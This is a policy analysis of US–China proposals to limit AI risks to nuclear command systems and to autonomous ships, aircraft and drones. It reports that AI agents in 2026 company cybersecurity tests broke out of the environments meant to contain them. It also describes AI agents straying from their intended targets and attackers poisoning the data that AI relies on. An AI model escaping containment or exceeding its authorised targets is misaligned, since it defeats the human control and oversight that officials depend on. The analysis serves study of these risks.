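By May 2026, AI models were finding software flaws that human experts had overlooked for decades. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article published just before the two presidents met in Beijing, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples and predicted that Chinese models would soon have comparable abilities. This matters for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems because they combine old and new components that engineers have patched and modified over many years. Even the few people allowed to examine these systems find them hard to understand fully.

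AI makes it harder for a government to feel safe, even if it does not make NC3 easier to break into. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws first. But an official who learns that a rival has a better model cannot know which flaws the rival has already found, so may take a small anomaly more seriously.

AI also gives intruders a new target. Officers can see when a hacker has blocked a radar's signal, but if a hacker poisons the data that an AI system uses to interpret the radar, the screen may look normal and be wrong. Lora Saalman, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy who also wrote for Kim's collection, described how attackers could use machine learning to create fake orders or corrupt surveillance data. A side's own AI can raise false alarms without interference, but once engineers have found an intruder, officers also have to consider whether someone faked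 an alarm or suppressed a real one.

Even the government that orders an AI-run operation may find its effects hard to predict. Malware sometimes spreads beyond its target, and an AI agent, which chooses many of its own steps, could stray from a conventional network into a nuclear one while following a broad instruction. According to a summary by Ben Hayum of CNAS, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) reported in summer 2026 that agents had broken out of the environments meant to hold them during tests on cybersecurity tasks. These incidents show that skilled developers can misjudge where an agent will go, although they occurred in company tests rather than military operations and don't show that an agent could get into NC3. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, want Washington and Beijing to discuss what happens when an AI system attacks the wrong target.

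The victim would have to interpret such an accident without knowing it was accidental. Writing with colleagues, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, warned that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. If American officials discovered an AI agent in an early-warning network, a Chinese assurance that the agent had got there by mistake would sound like an excuse, even if it were true.

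### What the experts recommended

The authors of the Carnegie study agreed that the two countries should reduce cyber risks to NC3, but they could not agree that a ban on intrusion was the way to do it. They described four ways to design one:

- The two governments agree on a general description of core NC3. It could include command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons, the links between them, and essential support such as power supplies.
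- Each government names some of its own systems as off limits and gives the other a list.
- Neither government names anything in advance. If one finds the other in a system it considers core, it says so, and the intruder must leave at once or give an explanation that the victim finds reassuring.
- Any of these commitments applies only in peacetime and lapses if fighting starts.

The Chinese participants thought that such restraint would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. They also said that China would not be inclined to attack American NC3 in this way, because they doubted that China could do so effectively. This makes their support a little less impressive, since they had little to lose by proposing to ban a kind of attack they thought China was weak at.

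The American participants worried that a ban would weaken deterrence. They assumed that China would start any war, and they did not want to give up a way to limit the missiles it could fire. They also doubted that China would keep its promise. They preferred that each government study the risks privately, in classified reviews and exercises that brought cyber operators and nuclear officials together.

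The study proposed several lesser commitments. Each government could tell the other that it would view any attempt to interfere with its NC3 as a grave threat, and acknowledge that the other held the same view. Each could also promise that only leaders senior enough to authorize nuclear use could approve an attack on nuclear weapons or NC3, including by cyber means. American and Chinese leaders presumably already reserve the decision to bomb such targets for themselves, but that rule may not cover hacking. In 2018, the United States reportedly made it easier to approve offensive cyber operations that fall below the level of a use of force.

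A separate agreement could protect early-warning and other strategic satellites. It might prohibit spoofing, which sends false signals and could show officers missiles that do not exist. It might still allow jamming, which only blocks real signals, though this could leave officers unable to see an actual launch.

The two sides' positions were reversed on controlling third parties, such as hackers who work from a country's territory or with its tools. The Americans were keen on a commitment, but the Chinese doubted that it was feasible. All the participants agreed that the two governments should quickly begin talks about cyber risks to NC3.

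Later proposals have come from individuals. In Kim's collection, which appeared in the same month as the Carnegie study, Lyu and Segal both supported restraint in intruding into nuclear command systems. Lyu favored discussing commitments, while Segal suggested that each side consider a public statement of self-restraint. Kim listed putting these systems off-limits among the recommendations many contributors shared, but cautioned that they might not all endorse it. Kahl and Jiang each spoke only for themselves.

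Other experts left out a promise to leave NC3 alone when they met for Track II talks in July 2025, judging by the account in Peach (2026), *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*. The Americans and Chinese at that meeting suggested missile launch notifications, talks on incidents at sea and in space, more unofficial dialogue, and discussion of the responsible use of new technologies.

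### Why no official pledge has followed

Jiang wrote in 2026 that the earlier Track II warnings about cyberattacks and nuclear command had not shown up in US–China policy. A month later, Qi Haotian wrote in the Tsinghua center's report that unofficial talks on military AI had produced "tangible policy impact". Both could be right, because Qi was writing about military AI in general, where the two presidents have at least endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, while Jiang was writing about a narrower problem on which they have agreed nothing in public. Either government could also have tightened its own rules for cyber operations without telling anyone, so Jiang's judgment is weak evidence of what officials have done privately.

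No official in Washington or Beijing appears to have publicly rejected the pledge by name. The documented official disagreements are about cyber operations and nuclear talks more generally. The United States has insisted that little progress is possible while China will not acknowledge its offensive cyber weapons or discuss how it would use them. This complaint is reasonable, because a promise not to use a weapon means less from a government that does not admit to having it. China has wanted the United States to admit that American cyber forces are superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

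The governments also disagree about whether trust has to come before specific agreements. Chinese officials think it does, while American officials think that specific acts of restraint build trust. On the pledge, however, Chinese experts favored a specific restraint and American experts held back. What each side would give up therefore explains these positions better than the disagreement about trust does.

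#### What the American military would lose

The experts' main objection is probably close to official thinking, though this is an inference. Segal expects American forces to use cyberattacks and long-range strikes against Chinese command networks early in a war, partly to counter Chinese attacks on American forces in the western Pacific. Chinese military analysts also stress attacking enemy command systems, satellites and communications at the start of a war. Because many of these networks may also serve nuclear forces, a broad pledge would put some of the most valuable targets in a conventional war off limits.

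American planners may also want to attack nuclear command itself. Levite and colleagues thought that in extreme circumstances the United States would probably use cyber and conventional weapons against China's nuclear forces before they could fire, to limit damage to itself and its allies. Saalman found Chinese experts particularly interested in how machine learning could improve these "left-of-launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off.

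Missile defense makes such operations more worrying for Beijing. Li Bin, a Tsinghua arms control specialist and one of the study's co-authors, explained in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that an American first strike could destroy most of China's nuclear weapons, so the United States would need only a few interceptors to deal with the rest. Hacking could reduce the number of missiles left to intercept. In a hypothetical case where 100 Chinese missiles could reach the United States and a first strike destroyed 90, ten would remain. If hackers kept five of those on the ground, the interceptors would have half as many missiles to stop, though the cyber operation had affected only 5% of the original force.

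Golden Dome, the missile defense project that President Trump announced in 2025, has increased these fears. American participants in the July 2025 talks replied that it would be expensive and was unlikely to work before the end of Trump's term. But the United States would find it awkward to promise never to stop Chinese missiles from launching while it is building defenses against them. The pledge comes close to accepting that China can always retaliate, which the United States has avoided saying, partly because its Asian allies might then doubt that it would defend them.

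#### Spying, satellites and accusations

Intelligence agencies have reason to want access to a rival's nuclear command systems, because it could give them early warning of an attack or evidence that none is coming. In a crisis, the second may be more valuable. A ban on all intrusion would deny both countries this intelligence. Some strategists also think that letting a rival discover an intrusion can deter it by making it doubt that its weapons would work, but this effect is hard to separate from the fear that could make it fire early. No government has cited intelligence needs as a reason for refusing the pledge, and none is likely to.

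The two countries disagree more openly about satellites. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 opposed using commercial satellites to intervene in other countries' armed conflicts. Jiang, explaining the Chinese view, fears that Starlink could quickly be put to military use in a crisis. The two sides' positions suggest that the United States would want a pledge to protect its early-warning satellites, and that China would want to know whether the pledge also covered a commercial network helping American forces find targets. Levite and colleagues' proposal to protect only strategic satellites was partly meant to avoid this problem.

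The two governments also accuse each other of cyberattacks. Washington blames China for several campaigns that it calls "Typhoon". In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence of American attacks since 2022 on the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Such disputes have ended talks before. After the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, the two countries abandoned a cyber working group they had set up a year earlier.

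The United States has also lost patience with nuclear talks at times. From 2004 to 2019, experts and officials met 22 times in a semi-official nuclear dialogue that cost the Pentagon about $5 million. According to Roberts (2020), *Taking Stock*, the Pentagon ended its support because fewer Chinese were taking part and China still would not agree to official talks. Li Bin blames Washington for much of the earlier trouble. For example, he says George W. Bush's administration had strategic stability removed from the agenda of another long-running conference. Chatham House reported that in May 2026 American negotiators wanted to discuss the growth of China's arsenal, which China had already refused to do.

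The official AI dialogue that followed that month's summit may not be the place for the pledge either. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended limiting the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cybersecurity, instead of an arms-control-style deal.

### The 2015 cyber agreement

American skeptics often point to a promise Xi Jinping made in September 2015, when he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property. Officials had discussed a more ambitious deal beforehand. *US and China reportedly working on an arms accord to limit cyber*, a news report from that month, described a possible agreement not to use certain kinds of cyberattack in peacetime. The final agreement did not cover nuclear command or ordinary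 government spying.

The two sides disagree about whether China kept the agreement. Segal writes that China seems to have used the time to reorganize its cyber forces and soon went back to attacking private companies. Stokes and Remler also cite the agreement as an example of Beijing's poor record, although they still favor talks on military AI. Lyu reports that China firmly believes it has kept its word. The agreement included no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it, so the dispute has never been settled.

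The 2015 experience is a fair warning against another promise with the same gaps, but it is a better argument against a ban on spying than against a ban on peacetime disruption. Spying is always tempting, and stealing trade secrets is reliably profitable. Shutting down a rival's nuclear command in peacetime would be enormously dangerous and bring no obvious gain.

Obama and Xi also welcomed a set of UN norms that year, which American and Chinese experts had helped to write. Under one of them, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure that serves the public in peacetime. This arguably protects a power grid that also supplies a command post, but it does not clearly protect the command post itself or rule out spying on either.

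### Would a narrower pledge answer the objections?

A pledge limited to peacetime is meant to leave both militaries free to attack command networks once a war begins, but a ban on peacetime intrusion would take away much of that option. Hackers usually have to prepare such attacks in advance, so a military that stayed out of a network in peacetime might have no way to disable it on the first day of a war. The ban would also take away intelligence that governments want before a war.

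A peacetime ban on disruption alone would require both sides to give up much less, but it would also achieve much less. Both could still spy on each other's systems and prepare to disrupt them, so the victim of an intrusion would be as frightened as before. The ban would also lapse when fighting started, which is when entangled networks would come under attack and leaders would have the most reason to fear for their nuclear forces.

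Limiting the pledge to dedicated nuclear systems, those that serve no conventional purpose, would leave more targets available in a conventional war, which meets part of the American objection. It would not satisfy planners who want to be able to stop Chinese nuclear missiles from launching, because those dedicated systems are what they would attack. It would also leave out the satellites, radars and command networks that serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, where accidents are most likely.

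Such a pledge would need agreement on which systems are dedicated to nuclear forces, and listing them would show the other side's spies where to look. If China's conventional and nuclear missiles share a command system, it might have little to list. Or it could declare the whole system nuclear, which would also protect the conventional missiles that most worry American commanders. Washington would surely object, but China could truthfully reply that an attack on the system would endanger its nuclear deterrent.

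Kahl's version avoids the list and leaves human hackers free to act, so the American military may find it easier to accept. But it seems unlikely to last. As hackers start using AI for ordinary work, a ban on AI-enabled interference will either cover nearly every operation or depend on distinctions that nobody outside the operation can see. Kahl notes that the same AI software may be used in both civilian and military networks, and that outsiders can rarely tell which military systems use it. The victim of an intrusion would also care much more about what the intruder could do than about whether AI had found the way in.

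AI adds the risk that an agent will do something no official chose. The Carnegie study's rule on senior approval could address that risk more directly if governments also barred AI agents from entering or altering an NC3 system without a person's permission. American officials could accept this ban without giving up any target. But it would not reassure Beijing about a deliberate attack, and a president who approves an operation may still misjudge where the software will spread.

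Asking an intruder to leave, as the Carnegie study suggested, would do more to address the misreading that causes the danger. In the Taiwan example, Chinese officials could have told Washington what they had found before moving their launchers, and American officials could have withdrawn the hackers and warned their own analysts. The two governments might send such messages through the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026, if both agreed to use it that way. But China would reveal that it had detected the operation and that the network mattered to its nuclear forces, and the United States would have to admit, at least privately, that it had been inside the network.

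## Limits on autonomous ships, aircraft and drones near rival forces

American and Chinese ships and aircraft regularly meet in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, and the two governments have had written rules for these encounters since 2014. The rules largely assume that both craft have people aboard who can answer a radio, notice a mistake and fear for their own lives. Autonomous craft have nobody aboard, so experts have proposed limits on when they may fire, where they may go and how they should behave near the other side's forces. These proposals come from individuals and outside analysts. No US–China dialogue appears to have adopted any of them as a joint position, and neither government has publicly accepted one.

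### How an encounter could escalate

An armed American patrol boat with no crew might lose contact with its operators while sailing through the Taiwan Strait. If a Chinese fighter then flew low and fast toward it to warn it off, the boat's software could match the fighter's speed and course to those of an attack and launch a missile, killing the pilot. Chinese forces have taken similar risks near crewed vessels. *China's defense minister defends country's response to 'provocation'* (Yeo, 2023) reports that a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the destroyer USS *Chung-Hoon* in the same strait in June 2023. The destroyer's officers could guess that the other captain wanted to intimidate them.

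A Chinese frigate nearby has switched its defenses to automatic. Its software treats the missile as the start of a larger attack and fires on the patrol boat and on an American surveillance drone overhead. The exchange takes less than a minute. The frigate's captain calls the patrol boat on the radio, but nobody is there to answer. Officials in Beijing know that an American weapon has killed a pilot, while officials in Washington know that China has destroyed two American craft and can see no reason for it.

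In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz warned that an autonomous system could follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would never have wanted from a person in the same position. A human crew can make sense of an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which no AI system could do in 2021. AI models have since become much better at interpreting such orders, but commanders still cannot foresee every situation a patrol will meet, or be sure what a model will do in an untested one.

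Speed makes mistakes harder to contain. Algorithms that react to one another can produce results that none of their programmers expected, as trading programs have done in financial markets. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) lists delay, bureaucratic friction and political oversight among the natural limits on how quickly armed forces use their weapons against people. Militaries understandably want to eliminate delay, but delay also gives a captain time to find out that the first shot was a mistake.

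Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that since the arrival of anti-ship missiles, the side that attacks effectively first at sea has usually won. China's navy relies on missiles perhaps more than any other major navy, and Chinese doctrine stresses sudden attack. Commanders on either side who thought a war had started would therefore have strong reasons not to wait for an explanation. Shugart is describing incentives, not predicting what a particular captain would do, and he notes that accidental escalation into open war has been fairly rare.

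Autonomous platforms can also be difficult to stop. Militaries give them autonomy partly to keep them operating when they lose contact, so leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to recall them. Similar problems occurred before computers. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

Uncrewed craft could make encounters safer, because a government that loses a drone has no deaths to avenge. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. The drone was lost, but the two countries did not go to war. Shugart thinks drones could give leaders a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to show resolve or apply pressure without killing anyone. But the Russian pilot might have been more careful if the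 American aircraft had had a pilot aboard, so drones may make harassment more common even as they make each incident less serious. The argument also doesn't apply to the Taiwan Strait example, where the uncrewed craft kills people.

### The role-play and the 75% remark

Experts in the Track II series that met in Thailand in May 2024 had role-played a simpler version of this accident, between two countries they called Green-Land and Blue-Land. An algorithm went wrong, and one country's weapon unintentionally hit the other's aircraft and killed its pilot. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the participants very quickly saw that, between countries as suspicious of each other as the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". The victim would assume the attack was deliberate. To persuade it otherwise, the attacker would need evidence about the weapon's safety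 that it had prepared long before the accident.

The exercise is modest evidence of how real governments would behave, because the organizers designed it partly to make this point and the only public account comes from one anonymous American. The outcome is still plausible. According to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), Beijing misread a series of American actions in the autumn of 2020 as signs of a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. American officials helped calm the situation by saying through defense channels that no attack was planned or under way. Calming Beijing after a fatal accident would be much harder, because officials would have to explain an attack that had already happened.

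The same former official described an argument about how often such weapons could be allowed to go wrong. At one meeting, a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was really acceptable, and he replied, "What's the cost of that? One dead American?" The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking. No one else has publicly confirmed the exchange, and it would be unfair to treat the remark as China's position.

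The remark also leaves out what the 75% refers to. A safety level means little without a number of encounters, because a figure that sounds excellent for one patrol may be unacceptable for a fleet. Suppose an autonomous craft is 99.9% safe, meaning it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly firing each time it meets a rival. Over 1,000 independent encounters, the probability of at least one wrongful shot is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With a safety level of 75%, the probability would reach 94% after ten encounters.

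The former official also wanted the two countries to agree on how to investigate such an accident. Neither country would be likely to let the other's investigators examine its equipment. Yet each would want to know that the other had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

### Proposed rules for encounters

Colin Kahl proposed the simplest limit, a pledge that a person would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. In the same Brookings article, he suggested that each country notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterward share what it learned about safety. He also wanted standard procedures for contacting the other side when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended. Sun Chenghao proposed advance notice of deployments and reports after operations, and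 suggested contested waters as a good subject for joint exercises. The overlap between their proposals is encouraging, although each was speaking for himself.

Scharre and Horowitz proposed a broader "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, set up ways to communicate about ship movements and agreed to consult regularly. It reduced the number and severity of collisions, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. The new agreement could set rules of behavior for autonomous craft, provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and perhaps create a hotline for incidents. Each side could observe how the other's craft behaved, even though it could not inspect their code.

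The experts considered a "shoot second" rule, under which an autonomous craft would fire only after someone had fired at it. If both sides followed this rule, neither side's machines could start a fight. A country could also announce the rule by itself. However, *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that Washington would find it hard to prove that it had really programmed its machines to fire under particular conditions. If Beijing thought the threat was a bluff, it might test the limits little by little.

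Several proposals would have craft signal their status to others nearby. Scharre and Horowitz suggested using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is, because software can't be seen the way missiles can when a fighter pilot tilts a wing. They were cautious about the idea because "levels of autonomy" are hard to define and a military might lie about them. Shugart suggested a signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Similarly, a ship that cannot maneuver as the rules require already shows two red lights at night, one above the other. A signal like Shugart's could have stopped the Chinese pilot from flying so close, though a government could also use it falsely to disown a deliberate intrusion.

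Geographic limits are the closest to the "AI-free zones" that John Allen asked about in 2020. Scharre and Horowitz suggested that countries could keep autonomous systems out of demilitarized zones, airliner routes, areas where territorial claims overlap, or other countries' exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. But they noted that the most dangerous places are disputed, and a government that agreed to stay out might seem to be giving up its claim or its right to sail there. Shugart doubted that the two countries would agree on permanent zones. His version is easier to accept because either military could simply announce during a crisis that its uncrewed platforms in a certain area would be unarmed.

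Shugart also proposes extending the existing encounter rules to uncrewed craft. The table applies the main ideas to the invented case in the Taiwan Strait.

| Proposal | Whose idea | Would it have prevented the first shot? |
|---|---|---|
| A person authorizes any use of weapons | Kahl | Yes, if the boat holds its fire when it loses contact |
| Notice of exercises | Kahl | No, because the boat was on patrol |
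| Notice of deployments | Sun; Scharre and Horowitz | Perhaps, if it had made the pilot more careful |
| Autonomous craft fire only if fired upon | Scharre and Horowitz | Yes, because the fighter had not fired |
| Signal that a craft is out of control | Shugart | Perhaps, if the pilot had seen and believed it |
| Only unarmed craft in the area | Shugart | Yes, if the area included the strait |
| Encounter rules cover uncrewed craft | Shugart | Perhaps, if the pilot had followed them |

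### Human approval in the Taiwan Strait

Under Kahl's pledge, the patrol boat's software could still track the fighter and warn that it might be attacking, but it would need a person's approval to fire. For example, an operator at a base in Japan would check the video and the radar track, and might know that Chinese fighters had made three similar passes that week without firing. The operator would then hold fire and report a dangerous maneuver, and diplomats would complain the next morning.

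In the original example, though, the boat has lost contact, so the pledge works only if the boat then holds its fire. It might also turn for home. If the fighter really was attacking, the United States would lose a boat, which may be expensive, but nobody would die, and American commanders would have time to decide how to respond. This is why the case for human approval is strongest for uncrewed craft. A captain with 300 sailors aboard can't reasonably wait for permission while a missile approaches.

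Human approval does not guarantee a good decision. An operator with ten seconds to decide, poor information and a computer estimate of a 97% probability of attack might well approve. A mistake would then look worse than before, because both governments had promised that a person would decide. The United States could no longer blame an algorithm. This is arguably an advantage, because nobody would have believed that excuse, and commanders who know they cannot use it have a reason to be careful.

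The harder problem is deciding when an encounter stops being routine. The Belfer Center expects China's most likely move against Taiwan to be a blockade or quarantine, with coast guard and maritime safety ships stopping merchant vessels in the name of customs inspection. China would call this law enforcement. In October 2026 the US State Department accused China of asserting authority over waters that Taiwan has administered for more than 70 years, according to CNA's *US says China's maritime actions off Taiwan 'deeply destabilising'* (2026). If an American drone were escorting a tanker through a quarantine, Beijing could say the peacetime pledge still applied, while Washington could say it had lapsed. The two countries would do better to agree that the pledge applies until one tells the other it no longer does.

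### Rules written for crews

Accidents and near misses led to the existing rules. In 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot. After a dangerous Chinese intercept of an American P-8 patrol aircraft in 2014, Washington pressed for results before that November's summit, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. The two defense ministries signed a memorandum on encounters that month and added rules for air-to-air encounters in September 2015.

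The rules are not legally binding. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that the parties need to follow the air rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". One clause asks aircrew to refrain from uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. A drone would not break this clause, but many of the others are hard to apply to drones.

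Shugart found several gaps in the memorandum. Its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but does not tell them to avoid blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The rules on radio calls assume someone can answer on the usual frequencies. The air rules are ambiguous about how drones should avoid other aircraft and offer little guidance on what two drones should do when they meet. The international Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which American and Chinese naval officers helped to write, has similar gaps for uncrewed vessels.

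The ordinary collision regulations, the traffic rules of the sea, offer a partial safeguard. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) recognizes that they apply to all vessels flying either country's flag, including naval ships. A crewless patrol boat would presumably have to give way like any other vessel. But the regulations need changes, for instance to define who counts as the master of a ship with nobody aboard.

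In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart proposed three ways to close the gaps, each going further than the last. First, the United States and allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines could declare that their uncrewed craft would follow the existing rules. Second, Washington and Beijing could extend the rules with small changes. Third, they could negotiate a fuller set of rules, including working radio frequencies for uncrewed craft, a commitment not to blind their navigation sensors or control systems, and a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. Either side could suspend these measures at any time, except for the nuclear ban.

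The right to suspend the rules would make them easier to sign, but countries could then suspend them in the kind of crisis where they would be most wanted. A CNAS scenario exercise suggested the same weakness. Rules like these are therefore mainly useful before a crisis, when they might prevent the accident that starts one. The subject had received very little attention. A grantmaker that funded part of this work reported in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that one workshop participant believed the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone combined had spent on it before.

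### The seized glider

The two countries have already argued over what an uncrewed craft is. On 15 December 2016, sailors from a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider out of the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The small, slow, unarmed glider collected data such as water temperature and salinity. The crew of the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, had been about to recover it. They asked for it back over the radio, but the Chinese ship left with it.

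The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other country had the right to seize it. China's defense ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to make sure it did not endanger passing ships. China returned the glider five days later.

The American claim was reasonable but open to dispute. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and the glider had neither. The convention also gives immunity to other ships that a government operates for non-commercial purposes, but it does not define "ship". Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the glider was an immune government vessel or US Navy equipment. Even if it was equipment, China would have had no obvious right to keep it.

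The 2014 memorandum did not settle the matter either. Under it, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent, but this protected the glider only if it counted as a military vessel. Extending the memorandum to uncrewed craft would settle the question for future cases. The United States would gain protection for its drones, and in return it would have to make them follow the same rules as its ships.

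The dispute ended peacefully, at least partly because the glider was cheap and harmless. If the same sailors tried to lift an armed craft out of the water and it was programmed to resist capture, some of them could die. Scharre and Horowitz's "shoot second" rule would not clearly resolve this case, because seizing a craft is hostile but not the same as firing at it.

### Why both militaries resist limits

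#### The defense of Taiwan

American plans to deter an attack on Taiwan increasingly depend on uncrewed systems. War games suggest that the United States could lose dozens of ships in a war over Taiwan and run out of long-range munitions within the first week, according to the Belfer Center. An advanced anti-ship missile costs about $3 million and takes two years to produce. In August 2023 the Pentagon therefore announced the Replicator Initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said she wanted Chinese leaders to conclude that "today is not the day" every morning after considering the risks of aggression.

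Commanders can also send small uncrewed craft closer to the Chinese mainland than they would send a destroyer. A geographic limit around Taiwan would take away much of this advantage. It would also be lopsided, because China's forces are already next to the strait, while American platforms have to cross an ocean or be stationed on allied territory. Washington could therefore see an "AI-free zone" there as favoring the attacker.

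These objections are strong against geographic limits but much weaker against Kahl's pledge, which would lapse in a war. The Belfer Center expects that in a blockade, American leaders would withhold fully autonomous weapons because they would want to decide for themselves whether China had crossed a red line. It also sees no clear advantage in using such weapons to escort merchant ships or watch Chinese ones. The pledge would therefore mainly forbid uses that a cautious president would reject anyway.

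Having separate rules for peacetime and wartime would still have drawbacks. A blockade could turn into an invasion with little warning, and American forces would need to switch their craft to wartime rules quickly. If jamming had already begun, some craft might never receive the new instructions. A commander might be tempted to loosen the rules early as a precaution, and Chinese officers would have no way of knowing.

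#### Surveillance near China

Chinese officials say the real problem is that American forces operate so close to China. In May 2023 a Chinese fighter flew directly in front of an American RC-135 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, blamed frequent American "close-in reconnaissance" and said it was up to Washington to end the missions. A few days later, at a conference in Singapore, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, told foreign militaries to "mind your own business".

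This position could easily lead to opposing better encounter rules. If the rules make surveillance flights safer, the United States can fly more of them, and if China helps to write the rules, it may seem to accept that the flights are legitimate. This is an inference about Mao's and Li's reasoning, since neither said it in those remarks. Shugart, an outside analyst and former American officer, goes further and claims that Chinese officials deliberately keep the perceived risk high to discourage American operations near China. Chinese officials say they are only responding to provocation, but his claim would explain why China has often rebuffed American requests for military hotlines.

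For years, China also opposed any agreement on encounter rules because one would suggest a rivalry like that between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to a news report carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. An agreement openly modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could revive this objection, and American diplomats might do well to leave the comparison out of the title.

The best reply to Beijing is that it has accepted encounter rules before without accepting American surveillance. By 2014 both governments had recognized that they could not settle their disagreement over maritime law, and that they could not let an accident wreck the relationship. Chinese pilots are also at risk, and the man who died in 2001 was one of them. Some Chinese officers have seen the value of such rules. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for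 US–China confidence-building measures, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

Uncrewed craft could make China either less or more interested in rules. If the United States replaces crewed surveillance aircraft with drones, Chinese pilots can harass them without risking an American death, so Beijing might want fewer rules. But if the drones carry weapons, or if China sends its own drones near American ships, Beijing would have more to gain from knowing how the machines will behave.

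#### Lost communications

The technical objection to requiring human approval for every shot is that an enemy could stop a fleet from firing by cutting its communications. The Belfer Center expects Chinese forces to jam satellite links, radio and GPS early in a war over Taiwan, and concludes that weapons able to work without human guidance are necessary. Jamming has forced Ukrainian forces to control some drones through wires.

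That objection is decisive in a war, where Kahl's pledge does not apply. It is much less persuasive in peacetime, when a craft that loses its link can hold its fire and go home, and the worst likely result is that somebody damages or captures it. The two sides could also agree not to jam each other's control links in routine encounters, as Shugart recommends. This would help China too, because an American drone still in contact with its operators is less dangerous to a Chinese pilot than one that has lost contact.

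There is still a military drawback. If Chinese commanders know that an American craft will not fire without approval, they can jam it and tow it away as often as they like. The United States could respond with crewed ships, complaints or seizures of its own, but it could not leave the response to the craft itself. This drawback seems worth accepting to avoid an accidental war, though officers whose boats are seized may disagree.

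### Policies and talks in 2026

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, sets guidelines for systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but does not ban them. Kahl's pledge would therefore be stricter than existing policy in routine encounters. The understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit might not cover such encounters, since it concerned only "major" military actions.

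Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), published in April by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the department as moving aggressively to field AI-enabled weapons. It argues that the most urgent problem has shifted from autonomy itself to the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operations than older autonomous weapons carried out. CNAS (2026) argued in March that the United States must both adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. Those aims can conflict, as they would in a close encounter at sea.

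China has similar ambitions and publishes less about its rules. Stokes (2024) testified that Xi Jinping wants the Chinese military to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035. According to the testimony, this includes a stage that Chinese planners call "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technologies throughout the armed forces. The Pentagon has also kept many details of Replicator secret. Outsiders therefore know much more about what both militaries want than about which armed autonomous craft they already operate near each other.

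Officers from the two militaries discuss these encounters at regular meetings on air and maritime safety, held under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, during the week of the Shenzhen summit. At both meetings they reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

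The Chinese accounts of the maritime meetings do not mention uncrewed craft. Officers may have discussed them privately, but there is no public sign that either side has proposed extending the rules to cover them. The two sides will have another chance to do so at the 2027 working group. Global Times reported that they had agreed on topics for that meeting, while China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) said only that they had exchanged ideas about the topics.

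A small change would not require a new agreement, because the 2014 memorandum allows the two sides to modify its annexes or add new ones by mutual consent (Department of Defense, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*, 2015). Adding the rules for aircraft took ten months. Shugart, quoted in Breaking Defense, expected negotiations on uncrewed systems to be "a tough slog" and thought China might be of little help.

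## Other proposed limits: civilian targets, training data and crisis messages

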